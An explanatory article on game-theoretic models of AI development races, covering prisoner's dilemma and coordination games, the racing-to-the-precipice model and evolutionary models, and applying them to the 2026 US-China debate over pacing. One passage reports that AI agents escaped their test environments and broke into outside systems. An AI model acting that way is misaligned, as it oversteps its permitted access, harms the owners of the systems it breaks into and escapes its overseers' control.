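# Models of AI races in which safety costs speed, applied to rival states

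## What is a costly-safety race, and how does a state differ from a firm?

A costly-safety race is a competition in which precautions lower both the chance of disaster and the chance of finishing first. Suppose two rivals are each close to fielding a powerful AI system, and each could spend six more months testing it. The tests would probably reveal faults that could otherwise do great harm, but they would also give the other side six months to field its own system first. Each rival has to decide without knowing what the other will do, and a faulty system may harm both sides even if only one of them skipped the tests.

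Economists, political scientists and AI safety researchers have built mathematical models of choices like this one to work out how cautious competitors remain. Most of these models describe research teams or companies. Governments now face a similar choice, and whether the models apply to them depends on which of the assumptions are true of a state.

### Three small games

The models use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

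Suppose fielding the system first is worth 10 points to either rival and fielding it second is worth 2. If each is equally likely to be first, each can expect 6 points. Assume for now that testing runs alongside development and takes no extra time, and that each side that skips the tests lowers both sides' expected payoffs by 1 point because of the risk of an accident. The numbers here and in the next two tables are illustrative, and the first number in each cell is State 1's payoff.

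| | State 2 tests | State 2 skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 tests** | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
| **State 1 skips the tests** | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both sides to test. In every other cell, a side that skipped the tests could gain a point by running them. Safety requires no sacrifice in this game, so competition does not discourage it.

The difficulty begins when testing slows development. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this case for two countries. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Each country chooses once, at the same time as its rival, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives up some risk mitigation. Exactly one country reaches AGI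 first and receives a payoff *A*, while the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other finishes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both incur a cost *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

A country whose rival stays at the baseline can therefore improve its expected share of the prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) if it accelerates, and it pays *c* for doing so. The character of the game depends on which of the two amounts is larger. Keep *A* at 10 and *B* at 2, and let *x* be one quarter. The improvement is then 0.25 × 8 = 2 points. If *c* is only 1, the formulas give these payoffs, with "tests" for the baseline pace and "races" for the accelerated one:

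| | State 2 tests | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 tests** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **State 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint. If the rival tests, a side gets 7 by racing and 6 by testing. If the rival races, it gets 5 by racing and 3 by testing. Both sides therefore race and get 5 each, though they would get 6 each if both tested. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if both kept silent.

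Now let the shared cost of catastrophe rise from 1 to 3, and leave everything else as it was:

| | State 2 tests | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 tests** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **State 1 races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

The result is a coordination game in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. A state that expects its rival to test does best by testing too, which gives it 6 rather than 5. A state that expects its rival to race does best by racing, which gives it 3 rather than 1. With these payoffs, a state does better by testing only if it puts the chance of its rival's restraint above two in three. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would do better by racing however confident it was of that restraint. The coordination game is also called the trust dilemma or the stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can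 catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both of the last two tables partly because of how Abraham and colleagues define the cost. One accelerating country brings on the full cost *c*, so a second country that accelerates adds no danger and restores its even chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two reckless countries were more dangerous than one, which seems at least as plausible.

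### Where the models came from

The oldest strand is arms race theory. Abraham and colleagues trace the idea of countries locked into outcomes that none can escape alone to work by Thomas Schelling (1960) and Glenn Snyder (1971), among others. They also draw on Robert Jervis's 1978 account of the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself alarms its neighbours, especially when they cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

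Economists first studied races through patents, a history summarized in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Around 1980, Glenn Loury, Partha Dasgupta, Joseph Stiglitz and others asked how market structure affects the speed of research, using models in which each firm chose its investment once. Later models let firms watch one another's progress, so a laggard (the player behind in capability) might leapfrog the leader or give up. These models had winners and losers, but none included an accident that could ruin everyone.

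AI safety researchers added the risk of an accident to models of races. The best-known early example is the "racing to the precipice" model of Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which competing teams decide how much safety to give up for speed. Fudenberg and Koh's model is of the same kind. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a shared danger arises once the more capable firm gets ahead of that research.

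Writers in this field often apply models of teams or firms to countries. Armstrong and his co-authors wrote about teams, but Abraham and colleagues describe that work as a study of how countries choose their precautions. Fudenberg and Koh define their players as profit-maximising firms, then add in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Substituting states for firms in a model is often harmless, because the same payoff table can describe either. But modelers choose payoffs with a particular kind of player in mind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls, less steeply, with its rival's, so both firms earn more when they advance in step. This assumption is reasonable for two companies that sell into a growing market. Two states that measure their armed forces against each other may gain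 little from advancing in step, and could both end up less secure. A firm in this model also loses only its future profits in a disaster, whereas most governments would presumably also count the harm to their own population.

### How a state differs from a firm

A government can impose the same testing rule on two competing firms, enforce a contract between them or punish the one that cheats. States have no such authority above them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, though they do not mean disorder by it. States sign treaties and often keep them, but they largely have to check and enforce compliance themselves.

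Anarchy matters more because a state cannot escape the consequences of a race by quitting. A company that finds a race too dangerous or too expensive can sell the business and do something else, but a country that declines to build a technology still has to live alongside the countries that built it.

Losing can also be worse for a state than for a firm. The owners of a failed company generally lose only what they invested, while a state that loses the race can lose a war, its territory or its independence.

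The harm from accidents, on the other hand, falls partly on both sides. In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to the American company OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists a Medicare statistics portal and a state parks app in Australia among the targets. Some other failures would mainly harm the country that ran the system, so the shared portion of the harm depends on the kind of accident.

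Rivalry between states also has no fixed end. A patent race ends when one firm gets the patent, but two rival governments will compete again over the next system, and over trade and territory in the meantime. They are also likely to face the same opponent each time, because only a few states compete at the front of any military technology and states seldom cease to exist, whereas markets contain many firms and bankruptcy is common.

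Finally, a state's policy comes out of bargaining among a head of government, a legislature, ministries, armed forces, companies and, in some countries, voters. Abraham and colleagues leave this bargaining out by assuming that each country fixes its priorities and that its companies follow them.

Some of these differences are matters of degree. Large companies have factions too, and the usual model of a crowded market fits the leading AI developers poorly, because they are few and important to their governments.

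### The debate on pacing in 2026

Writers most often apply these models to the United States and China. Parrack estimates that the United States leads China by a few months in AI research and has about nine times as much computing power. Researchers had already written about whether the United States could slow down without losing its lead, and during 2026 this became a political question too.

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Pacing means holding capability growth to a speed that safety work can match. The signatories wrote that each company, and each country, is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also called for pacing in *We Must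 Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was now speeding up its own development, and that the OpenAI escapes showed what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The heads of several rival companies soon voiced support.

The three steps of Amodei's plan show how states differ from firms. The first places outside evaluators inside each AI company. Anthropic committed itself to this step, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others. The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries, though legal obstacles mean that parts of it would need government support. The third is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, which no higher authority can order. Amodei proposed it only "to the extent this is possible" and warned that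 compliance would be difficult to verify.

Within days, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, raised the standard objection. He ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Johnson also rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, though he expected the American and Chinese presidents to make commitments to one another. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump also treated AI leadership as a contest with China, and that he and his allies dismissed the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving.

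Supporters of pacing accept much of the premise. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei asked Washington in his essay to stop selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Nobody in this exchange recommends that the United States slow down while China races ahead. The two sides disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whether China could be brought to slow down too.

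Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the most common label for the problem, because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits a coordination game equally well, since slowing alone is the worst outcome in both. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a government would keep racing even when certain that its rival had slowed. Neither Johnson's remark nor the employees' statement addresses that case.

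The tables above give both states the same payoff from mutual restraint, but a freeze that preserved one side's lead would benefit them unequally. Chinese critics of Amodei's essay raised this problem. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while advocating restrictions meant to slow China down and widen the American lead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted experts who saw containment of China behind both American positions. State media have an obvious interest in that reading, but at least one American writer shares part of it. *How to Make an AI Deal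 With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, and to give up throttling in return for pacing.

In late September, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

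## How does the racing-to-the-precipice model work?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each competitor choose any level of precaution, from none to complete, and calculates the resulting probability of disaster. It can therefore show how far competitors will cut safety, while a game with two options, such as testing and racing, can show only that they will cut it. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford first released the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

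### The set-up

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ and does not depend on the other teams' capabilities. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works safely equals the winner's *s*. If it doesn't work safely, it causes a disaster.

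Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so μ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 0.1, the teams' capabilities never differ by more than a tenth of a point, and the order of finish depends almost entirely on who takes more risk. If μ is 10, the capabilities of two teams differ by more than three points on average. Even if the stronger team took every precaution and the weaker team took none, the weaker team would win only about one race in five.

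A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much worse that outcome is for the team than its own safe victory. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of *e* = 0.4, where a rival's safe victory is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

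Precautions slow a team down, but they also reduce the risk that a disaster will wipe out the gains from winning. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on a later version of the model in one of Bostrom's books, explains that if precautions only slowed teams down, nobody would take any, even without a rival. A team that can win only by causing a disaster gains nothing from winning, so it stops cutting safety at some point, which depends partly on what it knows.

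### When nobody knows any capability

Armstrong and his co-authors thought this case was close to the AI research of their day. Organisations knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work, so they could not tell how capable they were.

With nothing to distinguish them, all the teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. When the outcome is safe, which happens with probability *s*, the team gets 1 if it wins and 1 − *e* if another team does, so winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it. The cut in safety therefore raises its expected payoff by ε*se*/μ. But it also lowers that payoff by ε/*n*, because the team might have won anyway, and its AI is now slightly more likely to fail.

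In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. For two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, *s* is 0.5, so each team takes half of the possible precautions and the race ends in disaster half the time.

### When each team knows only its own capability

A team can now adjust its safety to its capability, *x*. With two teams, it wins if the other is less capable, which happens with probability *x*/μ. The added risk from lowering its safety by ε therefore reduces its expected payoff by ε*x*/μ. This reduction is small for a weak team, which would probably have lost anyway.

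The benefit is larger than before because stronger teams take more care, which lowers their scores. The scores are therefore closer together than the capabilities, and a small cut in safety is more likely to change the winner. If *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, the cut raises the chance of winning by ε/[μ(1 − *s*′)]. Multiplying this by *se* and setting the result equal to the expected loss from the cut gives *es* = *x*(1 − *s*′). The solution is *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*). For *n* teams, it is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

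At *e* = 1, a team with capability 0.8 thus chooses a safety level of 0.4 against a single rival, and a team with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1. The more capable team always wins, but that team may itself be weak and have taken very few precautions.

### When all capabilities are public

Only the capability gap between the two most capable teams matters here. To overtake a leader whose safety level is *s*, the laggard has to set its own below *s* − gap. Its expected payoff is then slightly less than *s* − gap, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it accepts defeat. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as *s* − gap is no greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently, *s* is no greater than gap/*e*. The leader sets its safety level to gap/*e*, or chooses complete safety if the gap is at least as large as *e*.

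Suppose that the leader's capability is 0.8, the laggard's is 0.5 and *e* is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and runs a 40 per cent risk of disaster. The laggard could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.3. Its expected payoff from losing is (1 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the laggard would lower its own enough to win.

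### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The following illustrative figures come from applying the formulas to two teams with μ = 1 and averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What the teams know | Formula for disaster risk | Risk at *e* = 1 | Risk at *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − 1/(2*e*), or 0 if *e* is below 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only their own | 1 − 2/[3(1 + *e*)] | 0.67 | 0.56 |
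| Everyone's | 1 − [1 − (1 − *e*)³]/(3*e*) | 0.67 | 0.42 |

Ignorance is the safest condition in both columns. Armstrong and colleagues call this effect an information hazard, a danger that comes from knowing something true. A team that learns it is weak has less reason to be careful, and a team that learns it is strong does not make up for this by taking more care. Even the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of μ/(*en* − *e* + 1), which is never more than the μ/(*en*) it would have chosen in ignorance, because *e* is at most 1.

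In the table, the risk at *e* = 0.5 falls from 0.56 to 0.42 when private knowledge becomes public. This contradicts the stronger claim in the report's abstract that danger increases as teams learn more about each other. The body of the report qualifies that claim, noting that public information can be safer than private information when μ and *e* are both low.

Whether private or public knowledge is safer depends on μ, because dangerous races arise differently in the two cases. When knowledge is private, a reckless team wins only if every team is weak, which quickly becomes unlikely as μ grows. When knowledge is public, the leader is reckless whenever its nearest rival is close behind, and this becomes unlikely more slowly. At *e* = 0.5, public knowledge is safer when μ is 1, but private knowledge is safer when μ is 2, with a risk of 0.19 compared with 0.23 under public knowledge.

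The information results also depend on the assumption that teams choose their safety level only once. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, one participant objected that a laboratory may become much more careful when its leaders come to believe their work is dangerous. Learning about its own progress could then make it safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, and secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm whose new capabilities stay hidden for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The 2013 model cannot show this effect because its teams have no time to respond. It therefore gives rather weak support to the idea that rivals should hide information from each other, and Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

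### What else raises or lowers the risk

Disaster becomes less likely in all three cases as capability becomes more important, because cutting precautions then changes the winner less often. At *e* = 1, the risk with two teams falls as follows:

| μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
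| 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

As μ approaches 0, the teams abandon precautions. Policy can do little to change μ, because μ depends mostly on the technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

Enmity is easier to influence, and "Racing to the Precipice" proposes trust-building between nations, shared discoveries and joint projects. Bova and colleagues used the model to study another method, a "windfall clause" under which the winner gives away part of its prize. If the winner must give half to causes that all the teams value, and each team considers such a donation only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster, then by their formula an enmity of 0.9 has the same effect as one of 0.5 without the clause. With two teams and μ = 1, the risk of disaster falls from 0.63 to 0.42 if capabilities are public, and from 0.44 to zero if nobody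 knows them. A pledge would be harder to enforce against a state than against the firms that Bova and colleagues wrote about, and they acknowledge that even a winning firm might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its pledge.

Lower enmity reduces the risk much less when each team knows only its own capability. With two teams and μ = 1, the risk stays above one third for any enmity greater than zero. If a weak team alone took more care, it would fall behind still weaker teams that took less, so the winner would be no safer.

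More competitors usually mean more danger. With μ and *e* both at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.50 to 0.80 if no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and from 0.67 to 0.83 if each team knows its own capability or everyone's. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. It similarly finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed.

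Under private knowledge, having more teams can instead lower the risk when capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is about 1.3 per cent with five teams and 3 per cent with two. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging groups to merge was the most useful step. Rival states can set up a joint project but are unlikely to merge, so the number of competitors is roughly fixed.

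### From teams to states

Before the teams can stand for states, several assumptions behind the formulas need a second look.

The model's most basic assumption is that greater safety means slower development. In *Superintelligence 28*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that this is always true, since customers may reward careful companies and some AI systems may work better because they are safe. Governments have no such customers, though their armed forces presumably also want systems that follow instructions. To the extent that Brundage is right, caution is less of a disadvantage than the model implies. He considered the model too simple to fit reality well and thought it useful mainly for examining assumptions.

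Each team also chooses once, without seeing what the others do. Armstrong and colleagues derive a single equilibrium for each set of parameter values, so trust between the teams makes no difference. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and adjust, and racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate levels of risk. States also watch each other, usually for decades, and a model in which trust has no effect leaves out most of what diplomacy is meant to achieve.

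In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption in a version of the model for states. They add a measure of decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which decisiveness is infinite. When luck matters more, cutting safety raises the chance of winning by less, and the risk is usually lower. They also find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high.

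In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions count, because the race ends once the first AI exists and the laggard's system never comes into use. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that with public capabilities the laggard's safety level is 1 − *e* times the leader's, so at *e* = 1 the laggard takes no precautions. Real competitors may behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who fell behind in a simplified race chose less safety. Unlike the laggard in the model, a state that comes second will probably complete its system anyway. In the earlier example, the leader's safety level was 0.6 and the laggard's was 0.3. If both fielded their systems at those levels, and the failures were independent, the chance of avoiding a disaster would be 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 instead of 0.6. The two sides might choose different safety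 levels if they expected both systems to be used, but the published formulas do not cover that case.

The model assumes that every team suffers equally in a disaster and that every team feels the same enmity (*e*) towards every other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and present it as an advance that, in their version, the harm from a disaster can exceed the value of victory. The older model can also represent this, because only the relative sizes of the differences between payoffs matter. If a safe victory is worth 10, a rival's safe victory 2 and a disaster −90, losing is 8 points worse than winning and a disaster is 100 points worse, so *e* is 0.08. With two teams and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is then zero if no team knows any team's capability, 0.08 if all capabilities are public, and 0.38 if each team knows only its own.

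Armstrong and colleagues' model excludes enmities above 1, which would describe a team that preferred a disaster to its rival's victory. Few companies could feel that way, but a government that expects to lose its country's independence might. Much depends on who the rival is. When a participant in the *AI arms race* discussion remarked that coming second in a nuclear arms race is not so bad, another asked whether that would still seem true if Hitler had put more effort into a nuclear programme.

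According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites the model, officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the model, with two sides and μ = 1, the risk reaches 10 per cent at an enmity of about 0.56 if neither side knows its own or its rival's capability. If both sides know both capabilities, an enmity of just over 0.1 is enough, because the two sides will sometimes be nearly level. Armstrong and colleagues do not estimate the enmity of any real competitor.

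## What do evolutionary models of an AI race predict?

In the racing-to-the-precipice model, every team works out its best choice and expects its rivals to do the same. In evolutionary game theory, players instead follow simple rules, called strategies, and occasionally copy the strategy of a player who is doing better. Researchers use the theory to work out which strategies spread.

According to Han's *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), John Maynard Smith and George Price began the field in 1973 with a mathematical account of contests between animals. Among animals, a successful strategy spreads because those that follow it leave more offspring. In models of companies or countries, it spreads because others imitate it. Both are forms of selection, though it is much less clear that anything similar happens among real states.

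In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) applied evolutionary game theory to AI races. Later papers on sanctions, pledges and networks build on their model, as does an experiment with human players.

### The rules of the race

Two teams, drawn from a population that typically numbers 100, race to complete *W* steps of development. In each round, a team chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs it *c* and moves it forward one step. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps, where *s* now stands for speed and is greater than 1. A team that always chooses UNSAFE needs only *W*/*s* rounds. The first team to finish wins a prize, *B*, and teams that finish together share it. The teams also divide a small income, *b*, in every round, and the faster team gets more of it.

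A team that always ignores precautions has probability *p*ᵣ of losing everything it has earned. A team that ignores them half the time runs half that risk.

Each team follows one of three strategies. Always-safe and always-unsafe teams never change their conduct. A conditionally safe team starts with SAFE and then copies its rival's previous move.

From time to time, a team compares its payoff with that of another team chosen at random. It adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/[1 + e^(−β × gap)], where the gap is the other team's payoff minus its own and β is the strength of selection. If β is zero, this probability is one half, whatever the gap. If β is large, the team almost always copies a more successful team and almost never a less successful one. Teams also occasionally try a strategy at random. The model predicts the share of time that the population spends with each strategy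 in the long run.

### When the prize is large and near

Suppose the prize is so large and so near that the income from each round hardly matters. The following table gives a team's average payoff per round, as a multiple of *B*/*W*:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Always unsafe** | (1 − *p*ᵣ)*s* | (1 − *p*ᵣ)*s*/2 |

Two safe teams finish together and share the prize. An unsafe team beats a safe one and takes the whole prize unless it suffers a setback. Its payoff includes *s* because finishing sooner spreads the prize over fewer rounds.

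Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 > (1 − *p*ᵣ)*s*/2, or equivalently, if *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*.

Selection favours safety only at a higher risk. A team that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival has an expected payoff of 1/4 if it is safe and 3(1 − *p*ᵣ)*s*/4 if it is unsafe, so safety does better only if *p*ᵣ is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). In a large population, the same condition determines whether one safe team is more likely to convert an otherwise unsafe population than one unsafe team is to convert an otherwise safe one.

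If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78:

| Risk of a setback, *p*ᵣ | Which pays more if every team does it? | Which spreads? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues argue that only the middle zone needs regulation, because in the other two zones imitation already leads teams to the behavior that benefits them most.

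The middle zone contains a prisoner's dilemma at lower values of *p*ᵣ and a coordination game at higher ones. If *B*/*W* is 100 and *p*ᵣ is 0.6, a team with a safe rival gets 60 by being unsafe and 50 by being safe, and racing is its best choice whatever the rival does. If *p*ᵣ is 0.7, the team gets only 45 by being unsafe, so mutual safety becomes an equilibrium. The game changes when *p*ᵣ reaches 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67. Between 0.67 and 0.78, two teams that trusted each other could both stay safe, but imitation still leads the population to unsafe development.

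Conditional safety does not help when the prize is near, although copying a rival's last move is a good defence against exploitation in many repeated games. A conditionally safe team starts copying only in the second round, when its unsafe rival is already ahead. Both teams then move at the same speed, so the conditionally safe team never catches up.

More competitors widen the zone of conflict, because a single unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones and a larger group is more likely to contain one. With five teams instead of two, the zone's upper limit rises from 0.78 to 0.94, while its lower limit stays at 0.33.

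The case for leaving low-risk races alone depends on how the model measures payoffs and social welfare. It averages payoffs per round, so a team gains by finishing early even if the total prize is the same. If teams cared only about the total prize, *s* would drop out of both conditions. Mutual safety would then be better at any risk above zero, and the zone of conflict would run from 0 to 0.67. Averaging is reasonable if a team that finishes early can go on to compete for something else, but less so if winning the prize ends the rivalry. The model also measures social welfare by the racers' own payoffs, which leaves out any harm to the public.

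### When the prize is distant

If the race takes so many rounds that the final prize hardly matters, teams' payoffs come almost entirely from their income in each round. In the main example, *b* is 4, *c* is 1 and *s* is 1.5. Two safe teams then get 1 each per round, and two unsafe teams get 2 each before allowing for setbacks. Mutual safety therefore gives a higher payoff only if *p*ᵣ is above 0.5.

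However, conditionally safe teams can displace unsafe ones at a much lower risk, with a threshold of 0.25 if nobody detects unsafe conduct from outside. A rival's early lead no longer wins it anything important, and the conditionally safe team matches its speed from the second round on. At a risk of 0.6, unsafe teams dominate when the prize is near, while safe and conditionally safe teams dominate when it is distant.

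Between 0.25 and 0.5, the teams end up so cautious that they lower their own payoffs. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in this range.

That conclusion depends on how the payoff formulas assign the risk of a setback. An always-unsafe team faces this risk, but a conditionally safe team that has started to copy it does not. If the copying team faced the same risk, its threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and the zone of excessive caution would disappear in this example.

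Outside monitoring also matters more in a long race. In the model, a team caught being unsafe loses its income for that round. This loss is serious if round-by-round income is all that matters, but trivial if the team is about to win a huge prize.

### Whose accident is it?

The setback in these models is a private risk. It strikes the team that ignored precautions and leaves its rival's earnings alone.

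Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a safe team loses some or all of its payoff when its unsafe rival has a disaster. When the prize is near, this does not change the thresholds, because the safe team has already lost the race and has only its small income from each round left to lose. A state that loses a race still has a population and a territory that an accident could harm, so this result provides little evidence about accidents that could damage both countries.

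### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

Several extensions of the model let teams influence each other's speed. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds safe teams that slow down an unsafe rival but lose some speed themselves. These sanctions reduce unsafe development in the zone of conflict. They can work even if they slow both teams equally, because the unsafe team gains nothing from its recklessness if neither team reaches the prize.

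When the risk is low, strong sanctions that are easy to impose also suppress unsafe development that would have given all the teams higher payoffs. The paper calls this over-regulation. The label is fair if only the teams' payoffs matter, but a government that also counted harm to bystanders might welcome the result.

With rewards, a safe team gives up some speed to help another safe team go faster. This lowers the minimum risk at which these teams can displace unsafe ones to 1 − (1 + gain − cost)/(3*s*). If *s* is 1.5, the helper gives up 1.5 steps and the other team gains 3, this threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. If the helper gives up more speed than the other team gains, the reward puts the helper at a greater disadvantage. Rewards do not cause over-regulation, but they are usually weaker than sanctions because safe teams that accept help without giving any outcompete those that give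 it. The paper recommends rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high.

Regulators often cannot know the risk of a new technology until people use it widely. To get around this problem, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose that two teams may agree to develop safely, and that only a team that breaks the agreement faces a sanction. A team that openly refuses to sign is not punished.

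At low risk, teams that refuse to sign the agreement spread, so the agreement does not suppress development that benefits the teams. In the lower part of the zone of conflict, the most successful teams keep their pledges, punish partners that break theirs, and develop unsafely against anyone who refuses to sign. Refusing therefore brings no advantage over them. If sanctions are weak, however, some teams sign the agreement and then break it.

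Either the other signatory or an outside institution can impose the sanction. Rival states would mostly have to sanction each other, which looks easy in the model because a team sees a violation as soon as it happens and can slow the violator down by the next round.

### Unequal players

In the basic model, any team can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places up to about 1,000 teams on networks, where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. A regular grid, on which every team has the same number of neighbours, gave almost the same results as the basic model.

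Networks with a few highly connected players, or hubs, produced much less unsafe development in the zone of conflict when the prize was near. Hubs take part in more races, so they can earn more in total, and their many neighbours tend to copy them. Making a small number of hubs permanently safe led much of the remaining population to become safe too.

The benefit almost vanished when each player's payoff was divided by its number of connections, which might be appropriate if every relationship takes resources to maintain. The benefit also requires a large population with many imitators. Two leading states and a handful of followers hardly form such a network, so the result is easier to apply to companies.

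### People in the same race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026, tested a version of the model on people. The researchers recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company in a race against one other person.

In every round, each player chose SAFE, which moved them one step, or UNSAFE, which moved them one and a half. Against a safe rival, SAFE earned 1 point and UNSAFE earned 2.4. Against an unsafe rival, SAFE earned 0.6 and UNSAFE earned 2. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending. When it ended, the player who was ahead won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. A winner could still lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen UNSAFE,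 multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 at the lowest maximum risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. The table compares what people did from the second round onwards with the predictions of an evolutionary model under strong selection, as Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, report them:

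| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 1.9% |

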